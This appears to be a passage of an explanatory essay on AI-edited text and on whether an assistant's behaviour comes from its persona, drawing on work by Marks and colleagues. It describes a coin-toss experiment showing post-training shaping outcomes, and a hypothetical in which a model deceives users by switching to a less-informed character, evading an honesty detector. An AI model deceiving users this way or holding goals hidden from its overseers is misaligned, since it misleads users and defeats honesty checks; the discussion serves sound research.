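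AI editing is making such text more common. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that when language models polish people's writing, they mostly keep its content but reduce the variation in its complexity by 21% to 50%. Desai and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on 1,559 recent public reviews, and it labelled 770 as AI-generated. The models named the human reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these.

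For such texts, it makes sense to ask separately where the ideas and the wording came from. Fable 5.2 did this on 860 documents in which each could come from a person or an AI. It was right about the ideas 97% of the time and about the wording 94%.

### Whether personas explain everything an assistant does

Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the Assistant persona, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs characters, and any goals belong to the characters. At the other, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant like an actor who could drop the role. People who hold this second view often picture the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

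One reason to think that a model's goals come from a persona is that adjusting an existing character is probably easier than building a new source of goals. By the end of pre-training, the model can already simulate people who pursue goals, and post-training mostly trains it to converse as a helpful person might.

Outside the chat format, chat models also behave much like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain-text request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. One might expect a hidden agent with its own goals to do something more purposeful.

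Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to copy. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. As developers do more reinforcement learning, more of a model's behaviour could come from that training. Marks and colleagues accept this, but did not find that personas became a worse guide to models' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

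One experiment counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view. In a conversation, the user promises to toss a coin to choose the model's task, which will be a probability problem if it lands heads and helping to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's text after "it came up", it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, its base model usually gave each about 50%.

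The Assistant wasn't speaking, so a pure predictor should have treated the coin as fair. The shoggoth explanation is that the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits may instead have spread to the other characters, or that the model may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The experiment shows that post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines, but it doesn't distinguish among these explanations.

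A model may also learn a simple rule for switching characters, which falls between the two extremes. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character is lying.

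Researchers could build both versions and test them with a detector trained to recognise the activations of lying characters. If the detector caught the dishonest Alice but missed the switch to Bob, checking the Assistant's honesty would not be enough to show that the whole system is honest.
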